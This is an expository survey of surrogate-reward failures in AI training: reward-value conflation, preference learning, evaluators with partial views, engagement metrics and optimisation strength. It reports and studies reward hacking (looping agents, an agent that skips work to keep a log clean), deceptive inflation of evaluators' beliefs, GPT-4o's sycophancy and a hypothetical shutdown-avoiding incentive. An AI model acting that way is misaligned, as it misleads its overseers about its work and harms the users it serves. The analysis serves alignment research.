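Marklund and colleagues name two features that together make an environment sensitive to conflation. The agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit other states with high value but low reward. Changing the example shows why both are needed. If the agent always leaves the common state at once (ε = 1), a cycle takes three periods, and going for the goal earns 7 per period in surrogate reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. If the agent cannot stay in the intermediate state, because the course ends on a fixed date, the extra reward there only encourages it to enrol.

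The example also relies on a very patient agent. If the agent counts each period 5% less than the one before, then from the intermediate state, staying for ever is worth 20 in discounted surrogate reward and going for the goal is worth about 23.4, so the agent goes for the goal. A designer could therefore cause the failure by making the agent more patient in the hope that it would care more about distant goals.

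### Taking the reward back

In the table, the surrogate adds 2 to the agent's reward for every period in the intermediate state. Potential-based shaping would instead add 2 when the agent enters that state and deduct 2 when it leaves. An agent that pursues the goal then gains and loses 2 in each cycle, so it still averages 0.19. An agent that stays in the intermediate state collects the 2 only once and afterwards receives −1 per period.

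Even V is harmless when the designer uses it as the potential. After subtracting the constant u*, the reward for each action is its advantage, which is zero for the best action and otherwise minus the loss from departing once from the best policy. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1.19 per period, and waiting in the common state earns −0.19. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that Ng and colleagues had singled out this potential as especially useful. It makes learning easy because the agent can see from its immediate reward which action is best.

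### Where such surrogates come from

Designers often reward progress to speed up learning, as with the simulated cyclist. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2016 boat-racing agent that was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. Using the employment agency's placements as the reward has the same flaw, because it encourages churn.

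The designer may also introduce the problem by accident when learning a reward from human judgements. In a common method, people watch two short clips of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer. The designer then looks for the reward function that best explains their answers, assuming that people are more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward. The assumed probability of choosing the first clip is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first clip's total reward minus the second's.

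But people look ahead when they compare options, as when someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people score a clip of behavior by the reward in it plus the value of the state in which it ends. A chess player would then prefer a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, even if the player cares only about winning.

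Suppose that people judge in this way and that each comparison shows two single moves from the same state s, one to s′ and the other to s″. A person compares u(s) + V(s′) with u(s) + V(s″). The method assumes that they compare r(s) + r(s′) with r(s) + r(s″). The starting state cancels in both cases, so the reward function that fits best has

r(s′) − r(s″) = V(s′) − V(s″).

If there are enough comparisons and they link all the states, the learned surrogate is V plus a constant (Marklund and colleagues, Theorem 2). The method therefore replaces the reward with value entirely, rather than mixing a little value into it.

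In the three-state example, the method would learn rewards of about 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying in the intermediate state then earns 18.6 per period, compared with 0.38 for going for the goal, so the agent stays there for ever. Yet when people in this model compare a clip of the agent staying with one of it moving on to the goal, they choose the clip of it moving on about 77% of the time.

Theorem 3 confirms that this failure does not require an extreme environment. Average welfare is −1 whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which for M = 20 holds for any ε up to about 0.93. The objection that the example is contrived is therefore stronger against a slight mixture than against a full substitution. Marklund and colleagues expect that longer clips would produce a blend of reward and value and still lead to severe misalignment, but they prove severe misalignment only for single moves.

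The result also depends on what the surrogate can reward. In Theorem 2 the surrogate depends only on the state, so the method can record people's approval of a move into the intermediate state only as a high reward for being there. Knox and colleagues let the learned reward depend on the action as well. They assume that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one, in which case the method learns the advantage and the best policies stay the same. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper that simulates human judges, adopts this assumption because earlier research found that it predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

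Advantage is a safe reward only if the method learns it accurately. Knox and colleagues consider tasks that can end, such as reaching an exit. If errors give some loop a total reward even slightly above zero, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent hurries to finish, even in tasks where it should keep going. In 1,080 training runs in small grid worlds, they compared using the learned function as a reward with simply taking the action it rated highest. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better.

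### Evidence from games and language models

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games using comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In one test, they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, the learned reward rose while the actual score collapsed. In one of these, Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top and stayed there.

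Marklund and colleagues read this as conflation of reward and value, and the game has both features they list. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent cannot repeat it, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. However, the case may be weak evidence about human judgement. Most of the comparisons in the study came from a program that looked only at the game score, and the frozen models were probably trained on such comparisons too. Such a program does not look ahead, so the reward model may simply have rewarded whatever was on the screen shortly before the points arrived.

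The runs with human judges are more informative. Ibarz and colleagues told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges still favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits" in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. Human judgements gave clearly worse results than the program's in three games but better results in a fourth, Beamrider, probably because the judges' hints helped.

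Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When judges continued to compare new clips during training, they could mark down a useless behaviour once it became common. This works well for a game in which anyone can see that the agent is stuck.

A looser parallel can arise when developers train language models with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as or instead of the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a model may reward steps that merely look plausible. In the experiments in *Stop Summation* (2025), training a language model on the sum of its step scores led it to produce more "thinking" steps, which scored highly, and fewer attempts at a solution. The scores did not measure value in the sense used here, but the language model could still be rewarded for progress without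 finishing.

Beyond games, Marklund and colleagues offer only hypothetical cases. In one, an AI therapist treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward learned from therapists' preferences would probably give credit for the short abstentions, because therapists see them as progress. The system earns nothing more once a cured patient leaves, so it might keep prompting one-minute abstentions for ever. In another, the designer wants a system to shut down, and the system earns reward for steps toward shutdown. This gives it an incentive to stay on and keep taking those steps.

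Marklund and colleagues accept that a provider would probably notice a therapist that never cured anyone and correct that reward, but they worry that the system would then settle on some other intermediate goal. They also concede that their definition of conflation, which requires the surrogate to be an exact weighted average of reward and value, is probably too strict for real surrogates, and they leave a general theorem to future work.

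### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to people's choices, one for the reward within a clip and one for the value of its final state. The agent then maximises only the reward function. They prove that this method recovers a correct reward function if people prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The proof also requires that people's preferences over whole futures depend on accumulated reward, and that they imagine a future in which the starting point eventually stops mattering.

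People's beliefs about the future can be wrong. Suppose someone watches a robot looking for treasure on a grid and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. They prefer clips in which it heads left. A method that assumes this person's beliefs are correct would infer that they want the robot at the left edge. With separate functions, the mistake ends up in the value function, which the agent does not maximise.

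To separate reward from value, the designer needs the right comparisons. Comparing single moves from the same state is useless, because the reward cancels and only value remains. It would be better to compare two clips that end in the same state, one of which includes an extra period in the intermediate state. The value of the ending then cancels, and people's dislike of the extra period appears as a low reward. Even so, Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate reward from value perfectly, and in an environment like theirs, a small amount of value left in the reward estimate could be enough to trap the agent.

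The method also assumes that the person and the agent judge the same states. Van Roy notes that people may keep track of a situation differently from the agent, so a designer would have to learn what people think is happening as well as how much they like it.

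## Judging welfare from what people see and do

An agent can earn good ratings for bad work when the people rating it see only part of what it did, as when a caseworker reads the files but never visits a workplace. Other systems learn from people's choices instead of ratings, and their designers have to work out which choices reflect what people want and which are mistakes.

### Evaluators with a partial view

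*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an agent maximises a reward learned from people's comparisons. It assumes that evaluators see an observation of each episode, which may be incomplete, and form beliefs about what happened. Earlier analyses assumed that evaluators see everything.

Write G(e) for the true return of an episode e, meaning the total welfare it produces, and o(e) for what the evaluator sees of it. Let B(e′|o) be the probability that the evaluator gives to episode e′ after seeing o. The believed return of e is then

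G_obs(e) = Σ B(e′|o(e)) G(e′), summed over all episodes e′.

If the same episode always produces the same observation, the reward learned from unlimited comparisons gives each episode the return the evaluator believes it had, up to a constant. An agent that maximises this reward therefore maximises how good its work looks to the evaluator.

As an invented example, suppose half of the agency's placements turn out well. A worker in a good job has a welfare of 4, and the file stays empty. A worker in a bad job complains and gets help, which leaves their welfare at 0, and the complaint goes into the file. The software has two alternatives to this normal procedure. It can divert complaints to a mailbox that nobody reads, which keeps every file empty but leaves workers in bad jobs without help, at a welfare of −2. Or it can make every worker complete long reports, which show exactly how the job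 is going but lower the worker's welfare by 1.

An empty file can mean a good job or a diverted complaint, and the caseworker has to guess which. Let θ be the probability they give to a good job. An empty file then has a believed return of 4θ − 2(1 − θ) = 6θ − 2.

| Procedure | True return | Believed return, trusting caseworker (θ = 0.8) | Believed return, suspicious caseworker (θ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
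| Normal | 2 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Divert complaints | 1 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Demand reports | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ratings from the trusting caseworker train the software to divert complaints, and ratings from the suspicious one train it to demand reports. No level of trust in between gives the right result, because the normal procedure never scores highest. It scores 3θ − 1, which beats demanding reports only when θ is above 2/3, and in that range diverting complaints scores twice as much as the normal procedure.

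Lang and colleagues define two failures that correspond to these cases. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates episodes, counting zero for those they do not overrate, and let E⁻ be the same for underrating. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

- *deceptive inflation* if it raises both E⁺ and the believed return,
- *overjustification* if it lowers both E⁻ and the true return.

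With the trusting caseworker, diverting complaints raises E⁺ from 0 to 2.4, because bad jobs worth −2 now appear to be worth 2.8. With the suspicious caseworker, demanding reports lowers E⁻ from 2.1 to 0, but the true return falls from 2 to 1. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan.

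Their main theorem is that the agent's policy must show at least one of these two failures if it maximises the believed return but not the true return, while the best policy maximises the true return but not the believed one. The believed return is the true return plus E⁺ minus E⁻. The agent's policy has a higher believed return than the best policy but a lower true return, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher under the agent's policy. This means that E⁺ is higher than under the best policy, E⁻ is lower, or both. The argument does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

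In one simulation, an agent had to install two software packages, and an evaluator read the log. If the log showed nothing about the second package, the agent had either installed it without errors or skipped it. When the evaluator considered a successful installation 90% likely, the agent skipped the second package. At 10%, the agent installed it but filled the log with details that the evaluator preferred not to read.

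### When the true return can be recovered

A designer who knows how the evaluator interprets silence can correct for it. With enough comparisons from the trusting caseworker, the designer can learn that if a complaint is worth 0, an empty file is worth 2.8, a good report 3, and a bad report −1. If reporting is the same burden on workers whether the job is good or bad, that burden is 1, because a bad report is worth 1 less than a complaint. A good job without a report must therefore be worth 4. The designer can then solve 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × H = 2.8, where H is the value of a diverted complaint. This gives H = −2, so the normal procedure is best.

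Without the assumption about the cost of reports, the same answers would also be consistent with a good job being worth 3 and a diverted complaint being worth 2. If those were the true values, diverting complaints would be the best policy, and the designer could not find out which values are right by asking this caseworker for more comparisons.

Lang and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Changing the rewards of individual states can change the return. If every such change in the return would alter the believed return of at least one observation, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, and it can be large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret. Potential-based shaping also leaves the reward ambiguous, but that ambiguity is harmless.

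The correction depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs. If the designer thinks θ is 0.65 when it is really 0.8, the same calculation gives a diverted complaint a value of about 0.6. Ignoring complaints then looks better for workers than dealing with them. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the return, but in this example an error of 0.15 is too large.

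Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings where the ordinary method had chosen a wrong policy. It found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The correction also used the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, which no designer would have for a real person. They concede that people do not form beliefs about the whole state of a complicated environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them.

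A caseworker who knew exactly which policy the software was following, and who reasoned correctly, would not be misled on average. Knowing that the software diverted complaints, they would treat an empty file as an even chance of 4 or −2 and value it at 1, the true return. But it is unrealistic to expect a caseworker to know the exact policy of a complicated system. It might be easier to combine ratings based on the files, which take little effort to collect, with a few from people who visit the workplace, which take much more.

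### Rewards that leave no trace

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that when a reward depends on states the agent does not perceive, the agent in general cannot learn to maximise it without further assumptions. This is true even if the agent can never make an irreversible mistake.

Suppose one of two levers produces a good state, worth 1, and the other a bad state, worth 0. The agent doesn't know which lever is which, and nothing it ever observes depends on the state. An agent that pulls the left lever in a share x of periods earns an average of x if the left lever is the good one and 1 − x if the right one is. The best policy earns 1 in both cases, so the agent's average regret is 1 − x in the first case and x in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, however long the agent continues.

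The essay's remedy is to let rewards depend only on differences that could show up in some observation. It proves this is equivalent to requiring an experiment, possibly a burdensome one, that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. If further conditions hold, including that the agent cannot fall into a trap and that the experiments do not take too long on average, it can learn to do nearly as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

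Such a reward can go unobserved nearly all the time. In one of the essay's examples, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows how many paperclips there are, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin them. The agent therefore has to open the shutter occasionally while it learns what the levers do, and otherwise keep it closed.

Many of the employment agency's blind spots are of this milder kind. It could call workers whose complaints had been lost, or test whether people's skills had decayed. The lever problem is more like that of a designer who does not know whether some attribute matters to welfare and could not find out from any data.

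### What engagement reveals

Online platforms have far more data on what users do than on how satisfied they are. A common inference is that people who spend longer on a service like it more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask when that inference is right. They assume a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, so any failure in their model comes from misreading behaviour rather than pursuing advertising revenue.

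A platform can misread a user the way a host misreads a guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away. In one model of this problem, a user sees one item after another, and the user's impulsive side reacts to each item first. With probability p, the item appeals to that side and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the user's reflective side decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side until it has had enough, which happens after each item with probability 1 − q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have been doing instead.

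The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). This gives

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If welfare would be negative, the user's reflective side foresees this and the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The following examples set W = 1 and double the length of a session in three ways.

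| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| Harder to put down | 10/11 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Drawn out | 0 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 20 | 10 |

A platform that records only average session length cannot tell the last three rows apart, although welfare doubles in one and halves in the other two. The developer of a browser extension that re-ranks the feed for users' benefit would have the same problem with the same data.

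Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement in their model is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold people for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is therefore a good surrogate when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per item. For example, if moreishness (p) is never above 0.1, value per item (v) is always within 0.1 of 3, and a session of the best content lasts 10 items, their bound implies that maximising engagement reduces welfare by at most about 2.3, out of about 20.

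Outside those conditions, maximising engagement can leave the user with no net benefit. From the starting point in the table, raising p lengthens sessions until p reaches 20/21, where sessions last 30 items and welfare is exactly zero. Any further increase makes the user quit the platform. The platform's session data would show engagement climbing steadily and then collapsing without warning.

Content can become more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish. If v = 3 + p, welfare rises from 20 to nearly 25 as p goes from 0 to about 0.68, then falls, eventually to zero. Early experiments would correctly show that users benefit from more engaging content, so the platform could easily keep making it more engaging after welfare had started to fall.

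A possible remedy in the model is to add reminders to take a break. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a reminder that has no value in itself and neither appeals to the impulsive side nor satisfies the reflective one. For the content that is hard to put down, sessions shorten from 20 items to about 16, but welfare rises from 10 to about 14. For the content at the starting point, the reminders lower welfare slightly, from 20 to 19, so the platform still needs to know which kind of content it has.

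### When creators respond to the ranking

That analysis takes the available content as given, but people make content partly to suit the ranking. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who compete for recommendations. Each chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait. Both increase engagement, and tricks do so with less effort, but users dislike tricks and skip any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept.

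If all users are alike and benefit even from content that took no effort to make, engagement ranking leaves them strictly worse off than recommending acceptable items at random. The simplest case is when clickbait takes no effort to add. Any creator whose content still benefits users then loses to a rival who adds a little more clickbait, so competition continues until the benefit is zero. Under random recommendation, creators gain nothing from clickbait or quality, so they post effortless content and users get the modest benefit it gives.

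The result holds only under some assumptions about users. If effortless content is worth nothing to them, their welfare is zero under both methods. Immorlica and colleagues also construct cases with two types of user who differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. Engagement ranking does better than random recommendation in some of these cases and worse in others. Real users also differ in this tolerance, so the theorem doesn't establish that an actual platform would do better by choosing at random.

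Higher-quality content tends to contain more tricks, because users put up with more clickbait when the content is otherwise good. Immorlica and colleagues found the expected positive correlation, though a weak one, in data on tweets, using angry language as the trick. Seeing that the most engaging posts are also the best made therefore does not show that the ranking is serving users well. When users are alike, making tricks harder to produce lowers the average quality of what they consume, because creators still need the tricks to compete and put more of their effort into them.

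In both models, maximising engagement can reduce users' welfare to what it would be without the platform, but no lower, because they can leave. The jobseeker who loses benefits by refusing an offer has no such protection, so software that maximises acceptances could make them much worse off than if the agency had never contacted them.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what a person does, needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Researchers usually assume that people choose the best action, or that they make random errors but choose better actions more often. But many human errors are systematic, and a program that models them as random will treat a repeated mistake as a goal.

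Suppose the agency lets a jobseeker choose between the fast and slow options, and the person always chooses fast. They may look far ahead and prefer short jobs, valuing them at 1.5 per period and long jobs at 1. Fast then gives them an average of 1 per period, and slow only 5/6. Or they may value all jobs at 1 per period but look only one period ahead, choosing fast because it offers a job at once, although slow would be better for them in the long run.

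The agency could tell these two people apart by watching what they choose when both options produce a job immediately. The short-sighted person would then have no preference, while the other would still choose the short job. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observation can rule out all other explanations.

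A person can be modelled as a reward function together with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer who can predict perfectly what the person will do knows only what the planner and the reward produce together. Every reward function fits that behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour whatever the person wanted. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy the observer chooses on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward that fits the behaviour. The lever example above is a small case of this.

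When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The program for "this person wants nothing and just behaves like this" is only slightly longer than that minimum, as is the program for "this person values each action they take for its own sake". Both explanations are therefore among the simplest available, although neither is useful to a designer.

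A person's behaviour can also be explained by reversing their true goals, so that everything good becomes bad, and assuming that they always plan for the opposite of their goals. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only a few symbols longer. This explanation is dangerous because a system that adopted it and pursued the reversed goals competently would make the person as badly off as it could.

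The remaining step, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove, is that the true explanation is more complicated than the useless ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. A true account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them. The theorems also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the true explanation the shortest program.

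### What assumptions and questions can add

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They hope that a few modest ones, combined with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest. Even the assumption that people are better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite rules out the reversed explanation.

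The model of impulsive and reflective choice depends on much stronger assumptions. It specifies exactly how people go wrong, and it counts only the reflective side's preferences as welfare, which someone who values idle pleasure might dispute. Under these assumptions, the platform can learn a lot from a few direct questions. If users say they want to see 10 items but typically see 20, the platform can work out that p is 10/11. If they want 20 and see 20, its content is not moreish, although it may still be drawn out. To find out, the platform would have to ask whether the time was well spent.

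Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a platform does not need many reports of satisfaction from users, because it can use them to decide how far to trust its engagement data rather than to rank every item. If changes that increase engagement tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement.

Answering a survey is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to surveys too. The designer has to assume that people answer sincerely and know what they want, and the paper cites evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Still, it is much easier to believe that people roughly mean what they say about their use of a platform than that every minute they spend there reflects a considered choice.

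### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated these tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

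Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards, by 0.17 standard deviations. These differences are not due only to people following angry accounts, since the most recent tweets came from accounts that the same people followed.

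In their ratings, users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. Yet earlier randomised experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. This difference between what people say and what they do would arise if the ranking appealed to their impulses, but it could also arise if some participants gave the answers they thought they ought to give. The ratings record immediate reactions to single tweets, so they cannot show whether weeks of such a feed would change how people feel about their political opponents.

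Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical feed for each person by ranking the collected tweets by what that person said they wanted. These feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's views. A designer who thinks people benefit from seeing opposing opinions would count that as a loss, even though readers said they wanted those tweets.

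### An update that users liked

Asking people does not guarantee an accurate judgement of their welfare either, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT‑4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

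OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour more agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

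This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own product, and it includes no measurements. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, among other things, and OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. The case is therefore good evidence that a model tuned partly on user approval became sycophantic, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

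Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use. The trial was therefore a poor check on the new reward signal, because if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do so during a trial as well.

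Users can overrate a reply even when no one hides anything from them, because they rate it before its consequences have happened. A user can tell at once whether a reply is pleasant to read, but someone who is told that an impulsive plan is excellent may not learn for months how the plan turns out.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI accepts that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be a better surrogate, but it takes longer to measure, and predicting it from early ratings brings back the risk that an unobserved factor, such as a user's mood, drives both. OpenAI also promised to block future releases if testers judge that there are problems with a model's behaviour, even when the trials with users look good.

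## How the strength of optimisation changes the outcome

A surrogate that guides an agent well when it considers few policies can mislead it when it considers many. Suppose the employment agency's software considered only two procedures, handling complaints normally and demanding long reports. The trusting caseworker's ratings would lead it to the normal procedure, the better of the two for workers. The ratings would mislead it only if it searched more widely and found that it could divert complaints to an unread mailbox.

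Stronger optimisation makes a surrogate reward less reliable for two reasons. The policy with the highest surrogate reward is often one whose surrogate reward overstates its welfare. A policy unlike any tried before can also lead to situations where surrogate reward and welfare are no longer correlated.

### Selecting on a noisy measure

Suppose the agency's software compares many matching rules and picks the one with the highest surrogate. Each rule's welfare is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its surrogate equals its welfare plus an independent error with the same distribution.

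Among 10 rules, the one with the highest surrogate reward scores 2.2 on average, of which 1.1 is welfare and 1.1 is error. With 1,000 rules, welfare and error average 2.3 each, and with a million, 3.4 each. As the number of rules grows, the surrogate overstates the chosen rule's welfare by a larger amount, but that welfare still rises.

With normal errors, expected welfare keeps rising with the surrogate score because very large errors are extremely rare. Other error distributions give different results, even with the same standard deviation. The table shows the expected welfare of a rule with a given surrogate score for three kinds of error.

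| Surrogate score | Normal error | Error with exponential tails | Error with power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 8.00 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

With exponential tails, errors become rarer by a constant factor with each extra unit of size. Expected welfare levels off at 1.41, and any further rise in the score comes entirely from error. With the power-law tails used here, doubling the size of a large error makes it only about eight times rarer. A score of 16 is then almost certainly the result of a huge error and is little evidence of welfare, so an agent that searches hard enough loses nearly all the welfare it had gained.

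Even in that case, welfare falls only to the average of 0, because the error is independent of welfare. The agent can do worse than choosing a rule at random only if high errors go with low welfare. The unread mailbox is an example, since diverting a complaint improves the file and harms the worker.

### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

Among human drivers, a higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded an agent for average speed in a simulation where it controlled a car joining a motorway. Small neural networks learned to join with little disruption, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. The far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average journey time also rose, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

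Pan and colleagues built nine pairs of environment and faulty reward. The environments simulated traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. The researchers also wrote down the true objective for each pair, so they could track both it and the faulty reward as they made the agents' networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. The true objective fell in five of the nine pairs, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

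The researchers deliberately chose faulty rewards, so the rate of five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real surrogates fail. The sudden drops are more informative. A designer who tested the smaller traffic networks and extrapolated would have expected a larger one to do even better.

An agent can also become stronger without a larger network. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the surrogate reward stayed about the same but the true objective got worse. In Riverraid, where their surrogate gave too little weight to flying smoothly, longer training improved the true objective at first and later made it worse.

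### Why welfare can turn down at a boundary

The triangle of achievable policies explains this rise and fall. Suppose job seekers spend 10% of the time in poor matches and 30% in good ones, so welfare is 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1. The agency idles for some of the remaining time. Its software then starts to maximise placements by always changing the policy in the direction that raises them fastest.

At first, the software can replace idle periods with both fast and slow placements. Time in both kinds of job increases, and welfare rises to 1.45. Once no idle time is left, the policy is on the edge of the triangle, and the software can make more placements only by replacing slow ones with fast ones. It therefore moves along the edge to the fast corner, where welfare is 0.67.

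Welfare does not always start to fall at an edge. If the surrogate is the share of time employed, the software reaches the same edge at a different point and then moves towards the slow corner.

| Surrogate | Welfare at the start | Welfare on reaching the edge | Welfare at the surrogate's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placements | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| Share of time employed | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.50 |

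In larger problems, the route has many such turns. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each unit of distance along the steepest route raises the surrogate by less than the one before. The direction of travel therefore turns further and further from the surrogate's arrow, and the risk grows that it also points away from welfare.

They turn this into a rule for stopping. The designer must first put an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the surrogate and welfare. The agent should stop before any step for which

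(rise in the average surrogate) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the surrogate's arrow).

"Distance" means distance between occupancy measures, and the arrow is the surrogate projected onto the directions in which the polytope extends. When the inequality holds, at least one reward within θ of the surrogate would fall if the agent continued, and the designer cannot rule out that this reward is welfare. If the rise per unit of distance keeps shrinking, stopping at this point gives the highest worst-case welfare of any point on the route, taken over all the rewards the designer considers possible.

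If we measure angles and distances in the drawing of the triangle, the angle between placements and welfare is 60 degrees. With that value for θ, the rule stops the software at the edge, where welfare is 1.45. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was below 27 degrees, the rule would let the software continue to the fast corner.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic, so it can stop the software too early. The employed share is at an angle of only 27 degrees to welfare, but a designer who knew this exactly and followed the rule would still stop at the edge. Welfare would then be 1.73, whereas letting the software finish would have raised it to 2.50.

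Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in welfare in 19.3% of their experiments, which used grid worlds, randomly generated decision problems and tree-shaped ones, with pairs of random rewards at varying angles. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. They recommend it where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

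In a comment on the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues, one reader predicted that the rule would usually stop too early to be useful. If the surrogate rewards the video-game character Mario for moving right, better play at first makes him more likely to fall into a pit, since a player who presses buttons at random stays near the start. If the true objective might be for Mario to fall into the pit, the rule would have to stop before he learned to jump over it. Another commenter answered that limiting the angle between the surrogate and the true objective excludes objectives so opposed to the surrogate. This is correct, but the designer still needs a basis for choosing the limit.

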